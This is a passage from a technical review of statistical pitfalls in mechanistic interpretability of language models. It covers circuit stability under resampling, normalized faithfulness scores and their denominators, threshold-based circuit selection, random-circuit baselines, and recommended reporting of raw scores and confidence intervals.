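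| Gaussian noise | KL divergence | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With a swapped name, the three measures differ on only one head, the harmful one that probability narrowly misses. With noise, KL misses three heads that the logit difference detects. Probability and KL also flag a head outside the 13 as harmful, the early one that the noise may have disrupted. No combination of corruption and measure detects more than 8 of the 13 heads.

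Under the two-standard-deviation rule, whether a head is detected depends on the effects of all the other heads. Suppose four of the 144 heads have an effect of 1 and the rest have none. The cutoff is then about 0.36, and all four pass. If another measure leaves one of them at 1 but shrinks the other three to 0.15, the cutoff falls only to 0.18, and those three are no longer detected.

The choice of which word to corrupt affected the results more than the choice of measure. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the two names in the opening clause instead of the repeated name, five of the six combinations detected all three Name Movers, and none detected any S-Inhibition head. Only the logit difference detected the two harmful heads. The discrepancy isn't necessarily an error, because changing the repeated name traces how the model works out which name to give, while changing the names in the opening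 clause traces where it handles the names themselves.

On the year-completion task with noise corruption, head L6H1 was among the most harmful heads by logit difference but among the most helpful by probability and KL. The logit measure may have contributed to this disagreement, because it subtracted summed logits for two groups of years that usually differ in size. Strong effects can be more robust. On the Python documentation task, the two heads that carry the answer to the output passed the cutoff under every measure and both kinds of corruption.

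### Circuits found on resampled prompts

A search that keeps only the highest-ranked connections can drop one just above the cutoff if its score changes slightly. Méloux and colleagues measured how often this happens by repeating searches on 100 resampled datasets. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them.

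| Model and task | Resampled prompts | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 small, verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, year completion | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Average, including an instruction-tuned Llama | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

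They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable under resampling. Only GPT-2 small on verb agreement reaches it.

Oddly, resampling one dataset changes the circuits more than drawing new datasets does. On IOI, Llama's circuits from resampled prompts also matched the full model less often, giving a different output on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The experiments therefore probably differed in more than the sampling, and the 0.56 may partly reflect failed searches.

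Some of the instability comes from the model. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection typically varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation exceeded the mean in many cases. When Wu and colleagues repeated their own step-by-step search on different samples of prompts, the circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as those from integrated gradients did.

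The sign of a score can also change from sample to sample. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), which describes the resampling entry in the competition, reports that 9.1% of GPT-2 small's connections on IOI had positive scores on some of ten samples and negative scores on others. For Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, the figure was 6.5%. A change of sign moves a strong connection from one end of a signed ranking to the other but doesn't affect its place in a ranking by absolute value.

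Méloux and colleagues also tried seven combinations of search method, ablation and averaging on an instruction-tuned Llama, and compared each circuit with the most typical one. The overlap fell as low as 0.086 on year completion and 0.071 on IOI. These values make the disagreement look worse than it is, because the circuits were tiny. On IOI, circuits of nine and six connections shared one connection, and sharing a second would have raised the overlap to 0.15. On year completion, circuits of 10 and 28 connections shared three. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the overlap would have been only 0.36.

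Low overlap between two circuits is also weak evidence that they work differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits when a copying task used common words than when it used rare ones. But the connections shared by most of these circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest of five models. The same tests did detect the difference in a small model that the researchers trained to use two separate mechanisms.

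### Seven choices at once

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems reach decisions. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts using the same circuit-finding software would file the same account. The study covered GPT-2 small on IOI and varied seven choices, with every option taken from published software:

- the objective that the search uses to score connections (six options that worked)
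- the ablation method (seven)
- the source of the corrupted prompts (four)
- the measure for judging the finished circuit (four, including logit difference and KL)
- the threshold that the circuit must reach (three)
- the wording of the prompts (two)
- the random seed that selects the prompts (five)

Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that reached the threshold. A fixed program generated a short description of each circuit's size and the layers where it was concentrated. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different descriptions 73.2% of the time. The most common description was a large circuit in the early layers (41%), followed by a small circuit in the late layers (28%).

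Mahale then calculated how often the statements would still differ if everyone agreed on one of the choices:

| Choice held fixed | Different statements |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Measure for judging the circuit | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Source of corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

The measure used to judge the circuit matters most, although in this design it does not affect how connections are ranked. Together with the threshold, it only determines how many of the ranked connections to keep. Yet when Mahale analysed circuit size separately, this measure accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in size, and the search objective for at most about 0.5%. The particular pairing of ablation method and corrupted prompts accounted for 78.8%.

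Uneven filtering may explain part of this contradiction. A circuit passed on comprehensiveness in nearly every case, but on the other three measures in only 22% to 37%. Holding the measure fixed therefore also changes which ablations remain in the comparison.

The circuits had a median overlap of 4%. Some of this low overlap is unavoidable because the circuits ranged in size from 10 to 10,000 connections. Even if a circuit of 10,000 connections contains all of a circuit of 10, their Jaccard index is only 0.1%.

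Size also distorts the comparison with random circuits. Among circuits of equal size, the real ones gave different statements 27.5% of the time and the random ones 42.3%, so the searches do better than chance. Across all sizes, random circuits matched in size to the real ones differed less often than the real ones did (67.7% against 73.2%), because every random circuit with at least 1,000 connections touches every component and so produces the same statement. Holding size fixed reduces disagreement far more than agreeing on any of the seven choices.

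Mahale also checked whether the circuits succeeded on the same prompts. They agreed 60% of the time, about as often as unrelated circuits with the same accuracy would. This finding and that of Bayat Makou and colleagues could both hold for one model, because Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the words in the prompts but kept the search method and the output measure the same. Mahale's results cover only one small model and one task, and Mahale had not yet run a planned repetition on Pythia-160M.

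### Growing a circuit until it scores high enough

Many studies choose a circuit's size by adding connections until its score reaches a chosen threshold. For each task they compared, Hanna and colleagues used the smallest circuit they had found that reached 85%. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender bias and factual gender, used a threshold of 80% and added 10,000 connections at a time.

With a rule like this, the gap affects the selection even though it can't affect the ranking. A circuit passes a threshold T when the amount it restores is at least T times the gap. If the sample overestimates the gap by 5%, the circuit has to restore 5% more. Write F(k) for the true score of a circuit with k connections. If the relative error in the gap is ε and the circuits' own values are correct, the number of extra connections is approximately

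T · ε / F′(k),

where F′(k) is the slope of the score against circuit size. When the curve is nearly flat, a small error in the gap adds many connections.

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, provides realistic curves. Elimadi trained one copy of GPT-2 small further on ordinary text and another on text with small disturbances designed to mislead it (adversarial training). The table shows how many connections each needed on IOI:

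| Required score | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model's circuit is smaller than the adversarially trained model's at a 70% threshold but eight times as large at 95%. Elimadi doesn't count subgraphs below 85% as circuits, which removes the reversal, but the size of the difference still depends on the threshold. Adversarial training also produced smaller circuits at high thresholds in other models and with a second training corpus, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the result.

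By the same numbers, a 5.6% error in the gap could change the circuit's size fourfold. For the standard model, a threshold of 90% gives 4,000 connections. If the sample overestimated the gap by that much, the rule would in effect require 95% and give 16,000. If it underestimated the gap, the rule would require 85% and give 1,000. In practice, prompts that made the gap too high or too low would often do the same to the circuit's value, which would cancel part of the error.

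The formula for the score also changes how strict a given threshold is. If the full model has a logit difference of x and the empty circuit has −x, a two-point score of 85% equals a one-point score of 70%. Requiring 85% on the one-point score is the same as requiring 92.5% on the two-point score. Similarly, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, rather than only the selected connections, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A search that keeps every outgoing connection when it tests circuits could therefore stop much earlier.

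### Reaching 100% by cancellation

A minimum score also allows circuits that outperform the intact model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a set of 189 attention heads that does better than the intact model, whether the other heads' activations are replaced with resampled or mean activations. This set would pass any threshold up to 100%, although it doesn't match the model's behaviour.

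Bertolazzi and colleagues avoided this in 2025 by requiring a score between 99% and 101%. They ranked connections using 5,000 pairs of prompts and tested circuits on another 1,000. Starting with 100 connections, they added 20 at a time and stopped at the first circuit that scored within the range. The resulting circuits had between 100 and 900 connections. This kind of search can skip over the range, for example if one step raises the score from 98% to 102%, and then continue adding connections.

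A more serious problem is that errors in opposite directions can cancel in their signed average of per-prompt ratios. Suppose a search tests three circuits on two prompts:

| Connections | Score on prompt 1 | Score on prompt 2 | Signed average | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 200% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 50% | 170% | 110% | 60% |
| 300 | 95% | 105% | 100% | 5% |

The search stops at 100 connections, where the circuit's error on each prompt is as large as the model's logit difference. A search that required a small average absolute error would continue to 300 connections. Errors are more likely to cancel in the average when some prompts have small denominators, because a slight overshoot on one of them can offset large shortfalls on others. Testing many circuit sizes on the same prompts also gives the average more chances to fall within the band.

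Some evidence suggests that the circuits Bertolazzi and colleagues found were not accidents of this kind. They kept only the connections that recurred across sentence templates, then combined the circuits for two types of arithmetic error. The combined circuits still scored between 97% and 100% in all four models. A balance that arose by chance at one circuit size would probably not have survived the added connections. However, these scores use the same signed average, so a circuit could still consistently overshoot on some prompts and fall short on others.

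## Reporting effects so that the denominator can be checked

Suppose a paper reports only that a circuit recovers 80% of a model's behaviour. Readers can't tell whether the circuit restored 2.4 logits out of 3 or 0.24 out of 0.3, and they can't recalculate the score with another denominator. They can do both if the paper gives:

- the output measure for the full model, the circuit and the empty circuit, and the ablation behind the last two
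- the unnormalized effect in its own units, with its standard error
- the gap, with its standard error
- the correlation between those two errors
- whether the researchers averaged before or after dividing
- a 95% interval for the score from Fieller's method
- how many prompts the researchers dropped, and by what rule

Fieller's interval depends on the correlation, which is easy to forget. Readers could calculate most of the items on the list from a file with the three scores for every prompt.

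*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, concludes that the field still needs established reporting practices. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that researchers publish their ablation settings, thresholds, datasets and code in a structured form, so that an auditor can recompute the statistics. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest the simpler practice of making a table with a row for each patching experiment and a column for each output measure. Including the two reference scores in the table would also show the gap between them.

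A confidence interval doesn't replace the raw scores. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, calculates a recovery score for each prompt, clips it to the range 0 to 1, and averages the clipped scores. This average always has a finite variance, and the intervals stay valid even if a researcher checks them repeatedly and stops once the evidence looks strong enough. With 2,000 samples, five IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads scored between 0.959 and 0.972, each with a margin of about ±0.005. The paper's reporting checklist includes the prompts, the interventions, the score and its interval, but not the gap used as the denominator.

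Clipping can hide a gap that is close to zero. Suppose the gap is tiny on every prompt and a patch moves the logit difference up or down at random. The ratios are then huge and about half of them are negative, so clipping turns them into zeros and ones with an average near 0.50. With 2,000 prompts, an ordinary 95% interval would run from about 0.48 to 0.52, so the average would look precise even though it is meaningless.

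### A worked case

Suppose a researcher tests a circuit for the IOI task in two models. The first model strongly prefers the right name, while the second barely does. The researcher writes 212 prompts, drops 12 because a name is more than one token, and ablates with activations from prompts that contain a third name. The values below are in logits, with standard errors in brackets. The errors in the restored amount and the gap have a correlation of 0.5.

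| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.20 | 0.50 |
| Circuit | 2.60 | 0.44 |
| Empty circuit | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Restored amount | 2.40 (0.10) | 0.24 (0.10) |
| Gap | 3.00 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.12) |
| Recovery score (ratio of means) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 95% interval (Fieller) | 0.74 to 0.87 | 0.21 to 2.61 |

The two models have identical scores, but the gap is 25 standard errors from zero in the first and 2.5 in the second. Wrongly assuming independent errors would give an interval of 0.71 to 0.90 for the first model.

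The final statement for the first model could be:

> On 200 of 212 prompts, the circuit restored an average of 2.40 logits of an average 3.00-logit gap, or 80% (95% interval 74% to 87%). We averaged before dividing. We dropped the other 12 prompts, which had multi-token names.

For the second model, the percentage adds nothing useful:

> We dropped 12 prompts with multi-token names from the set of 212. On the remaining 200, the circuit restored 0.24 logits (95% interval 0.04 to 0.44). The gap was 0.30 logits with a standard error of 0.12, which is too uncertain to give a useful percentage.

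Both statements should come with the table, because the restored amount and the gap don't determine the three raw scores.

### Errors in their own units

Researchers can also measure how far the circuit is from the full model without dividing by the gap. The average shortfall is 0.60 logits in the first model and 0.06 in the second, which makes the second circuit look better. But errors in opposite directions cancel in an average shortfall, so the mean absolute error is more informative. If the differences between prompts are normally distributed, the standard errors above imply these values:

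| Mean absolute error, in logits | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 1.35 | 1.26 |
| Empty circuit | 3.05 | 1.38 |

The first circuit is much closer to its model than the empty circuit is. The second circuit has a slightly smaller error than the first, but it is hardly any closer to its model than the empty circuit is. An absolute error therefore also needs a reference value, such as the empty circuit's error, but a reader can compare the two errors without dividing one by the other.

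Absolute error is hard to compare across tasks because units can differ and an error of one logit matters more when the model's top options have nearly equal logits.

Reporting KL divergence in its own units prevents this cancellation, but it doesn't show the direction of the error and it includes changes unrelated to the task. It also needs a reference value, because a divergence of 0.3 is poor if the empty circuit's is 0.4 but good if it is 6.

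### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

Another way to give an error a reference point is to ask how often a random circuit would do as well. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, published by Claudia Shi and colleagues in 2024, turned this idea into formal tests. The sufficiency test asks whether a circuit reproduces the model unusually well:

1. Run the proposed circuit and average the squared difference between its score and the full model's over all prompts.
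2. Build a random circuit by following random paths from the model's input to its output, adding each path's connections until the circuit reaches a chosen size.
3. Repeat this until there are 100 random circuits, and measure their errors in the same way.
4. Count how many of them have a larger error than the proposed circuit.
5. Use a binomial test to check whether a circuit that beats only 90% of random circuits could plausibly have reached that count by chance.

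At the 5% significance level, the proposed circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100.

The partial necessity test uses the same steps but ablates each circuit instead of keeping it. The proposed circuit passes if ablating it usually does more damage than ablating a random one. The random circuits can come from the whole model or only from connections outside the proposed circuit. Using only outside connections makes the test easier to pass, because no random circuit can then contain any of the proposed connections.

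Shi and colleagues tested four known circuits in trained models, for indirect object identification (IOI), year completion, Python documentation and copying repeated text. On the sufficiency test, the IOI and year-completion circuits performed significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The documentation and copying circuits performed better than random circuits containing 30%. All four passed the partial necessity test when compared with connections outside the circuit, but the documentation circuit failed when compared with random circuits from the whole model.

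The 90% result is weaker than it sounds. Geng and colleagues list a published documentation circuit with 24 connections and an IOI circuit with 963. If a random circuit keeps each connection with a probability of 90%, it will contain all 24 connections of the first about 8% of the time, and practically never all 963 of the second. A large circuit can therefore beat large random circuits partly because the random circuits almost always lack some of its connections. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their flexible tests are sensitive to how researchers measure circuit size.

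In the partial necessity test for IOI and year completion, ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating the circuit when the replacement activations came from altered prompts. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that damage from ablation isn't enough to judge a circuit.

They also proposed three stricter tests that don't ask whether a circuit beats other whole circuits:

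- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

Two circuits in models compiled from short programs passed all three tests: equivalence, independence and minimality. None of the four circuits from trained models passed the equivalence test, and the IOI circuit outperformed the full model on only 24% of prompts. The copying circuit passed the other two tests, the documentation circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and year-completion circuits passed none. About half of the year-completion circuit's connections could be removed without making it less faithful. The copying circuit's result on the independence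 test is weak evidence, because a circuit passes when the test finds no relationship, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test would miss one.

### All 75 circuits beat all their random rivals

In 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of the 75 circuits they found for copying word sequences with 100 random sets of the same number of connections. Every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets.

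A circuit that beats 100 out of 100 random sets of connections of the same size probably beats at least 97% of all such sets (95% confidence). This rules out the task being so easy that nearly any such set would do.

But the random sets were a weak baseline, because Bayat Makou and colleagues drew connections uniformly from the whole model without requiring them to form paths from input to output. Copying normally needs a three-step path, through a head that looks at the previous word and another that uses the match to find the next one. In the largest model, the circuits kept about 2.8% of the connections, and a random set of that size has about a 1 in 45,000 chance of containing all three connections of a particular three-step path. Most random sets would probably have failed simply because they broke the path. The random paths of Shi and colleagues are a fairer comparison, since every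 random circuit can carry some signal to the output.

Comparing circuits with random sets also can't show which of several good circuits is best. Two circuits from the same model both beat every random set, yet they shared on average 37% to 79% of their combined connections, depending on the model and word frequency.

Still, some circuits fail even a weak comparison. Wu and Barez searched Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for circuits that explain its answers to single astronomy questions. With a standard search method, the circuits did better than random ones only once they included about 100,000 connections, or 25.9% of the model. A better search found much smaller circuits that worked, so the earlier circuits had failed the comparison because of the search method.

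### Choosing the random sets

The properties that the random sets share with the circuit determine what the comparison can show. Neuroscientists also have to choose which properties to preserve when they compare a brain's wiring with randomized wiring. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) describes the standard advice, which is to randomize the property under test and keep other properties fixed. If a circuit's heads are mostly in late layers, random heads from all layers differ from them in both position and identity, so a difference in performance could come from either.

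*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares its chosen features with random ones that match them in number, distribution over layers and eligibility for selection. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) compares its results with several kinds of randomized data and requires them to exceed the most demanding baseline. It reports that the choice of randomization was among its most consequential decisions.

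The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that with B random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). That is 0.0099 for 100 draws and 0.048 for 20. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses 10 random sets of components for each ablation. Averaging their effects gives a useful estimate of general damage, but ranking the ablation's effect against theirs cannot give a p-value below 0.09.

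Comparing a circuit with nearly correct circuits of the same size is a much harder test than comparing it with random sets, because a circuit could score better than every random set and still score worse than a slightly edited version of itself. Geng and colleagues made such alternatives by replacing between one component and 75% of the components in published circuits, then compared them in pairs. On four tasks, KL divergence favored the circuit that reproduced fewer of the model's answers in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs, even when both tests used the same kind of ablation. (For year completion, they counted correct answers instead.)

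A circuit's rank among random circuits has no units, but ranks may not be comparable across tasks because their meaning depends on how researchers draw the random circuits. A rank also doesn't show how much better the circuit performs. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* instead reports the difference in faithfulness. At the size where its circuits first reached 85% faithfulness, they scored 86 to 94 percentage points above random circuits in four models, so the random ones recovered almost nothing. This difference is more informative than a rank, but unlike a rank, it depends on dividing by the gap.

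### When to keep the percentage

Unlike these alternatives, a normalized score can combine results from a task measured in logits with results from one measured in probabilities. It remains the better summary for such comparisons if every gap is many standard errors from zero. It is also convenient for plotting circuits of different sizes on one task, where they all share a denominator.

A percentage is also appropriate when the question is about a fraction, such as whether a circuit reproduces most of the model's response to a changed name. In both uses, the raw scores can go in a table beside the percentages. For example, the raw values beside Wu and Barez's score of 1.32 show that its gap was negative.

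### Checking whether a conclusion depends on the denominator

Even with a precise gap, a conclusion may hold only for one choice of zero point. To check, a researcher can write down the conclusion, recalculate the result with another defensible baseline, and then look at the same result without normalization. For the first model in the worked case, swapping the two names is a reasonable alternative to using a third name:

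| Ablation | Full model | Circuit | Empty circuit | Restored amount | Gap | Shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third name | 3.20 | 2.60 | 0.20 | 2.40 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Swapped names | 3.20 | 1.10 | −3.00 | 4.10 | 6.20 | 2.10 | 0.66 |

The restored amount rises from 2.40 to 4.10 even though the circuit itself does worse, because the empty circuit's score falls further. The unnormalized effect can therefore also mislead if it is reported without the raw scores. The shortfall is safer for this check because it doesn't depend on the empty circuit's score.

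If the shortfall had grown in proportion to the gap, it would be 1.24 and the score would still be 0.80. The shortfall grew to 2.10, so the larger gap doesn't explain the lower score. After this check, we can still conclude that the circuit favors the right name on average and restores more than half of the gap, but not that it restores at least 80% of the gap or stays within one logit of the full model on average.

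The choice of baseline can matter even when the effect isn't divided by anything. In the year-completion comparisons by Geng and colleagues, KL divergence gave the better score to the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs when ablated activations were replaced with activations from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were replaced with zeros. Part of this difference comes from their definition of "worse", which always used activations from other prompts and so favoured that ablation. Still, a researcher who chose a circuit by its score under zero ablation would have good reason to repeat the comparison.

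Bayat Makou and colleagues report enough to run the whole check on one of their results. They had found separate circuits for words of different frequencies, and wanted to know whether the connections that appeared in only one frequency group's circuits were specialized for that group. They added these connections to a core shared by all the groups and measured the gain in accuracy. Then they divided the average gain on the other groups by the gain on the group the connections came from. The ratio was 81% in the smallest model and 97% in the largest, which could suggest that these connections are less specialized in larger models.

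That trend disappears without the division. The advantage on the connections' own group was about the same in all five models, between 1.6 and 2.9 percentage points, while the gain on the other groups grew from 12 to 76 points. An advantage of 2.5 points gives a ratio of 83% when the other groups gain 12 points and 97% when they gain 76. The rise in the ratio therefore mostly reflects its denominator, and Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the advantage as a fixed offset.

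The advantage depends on the baseline. It was statistically significant in every model when the baseline was activations from altered prompts, but in none when it was mean activations. With zeros, the advantage was at most 1.2 points and reversed direction in two models. The result with zeros is weak evidence, because zero ablation brought the larger models' accuracy close to chance and left little room for a difference. The result with means is more convincing, since the circuits still answered between 14% and 68% of prompts correctly.
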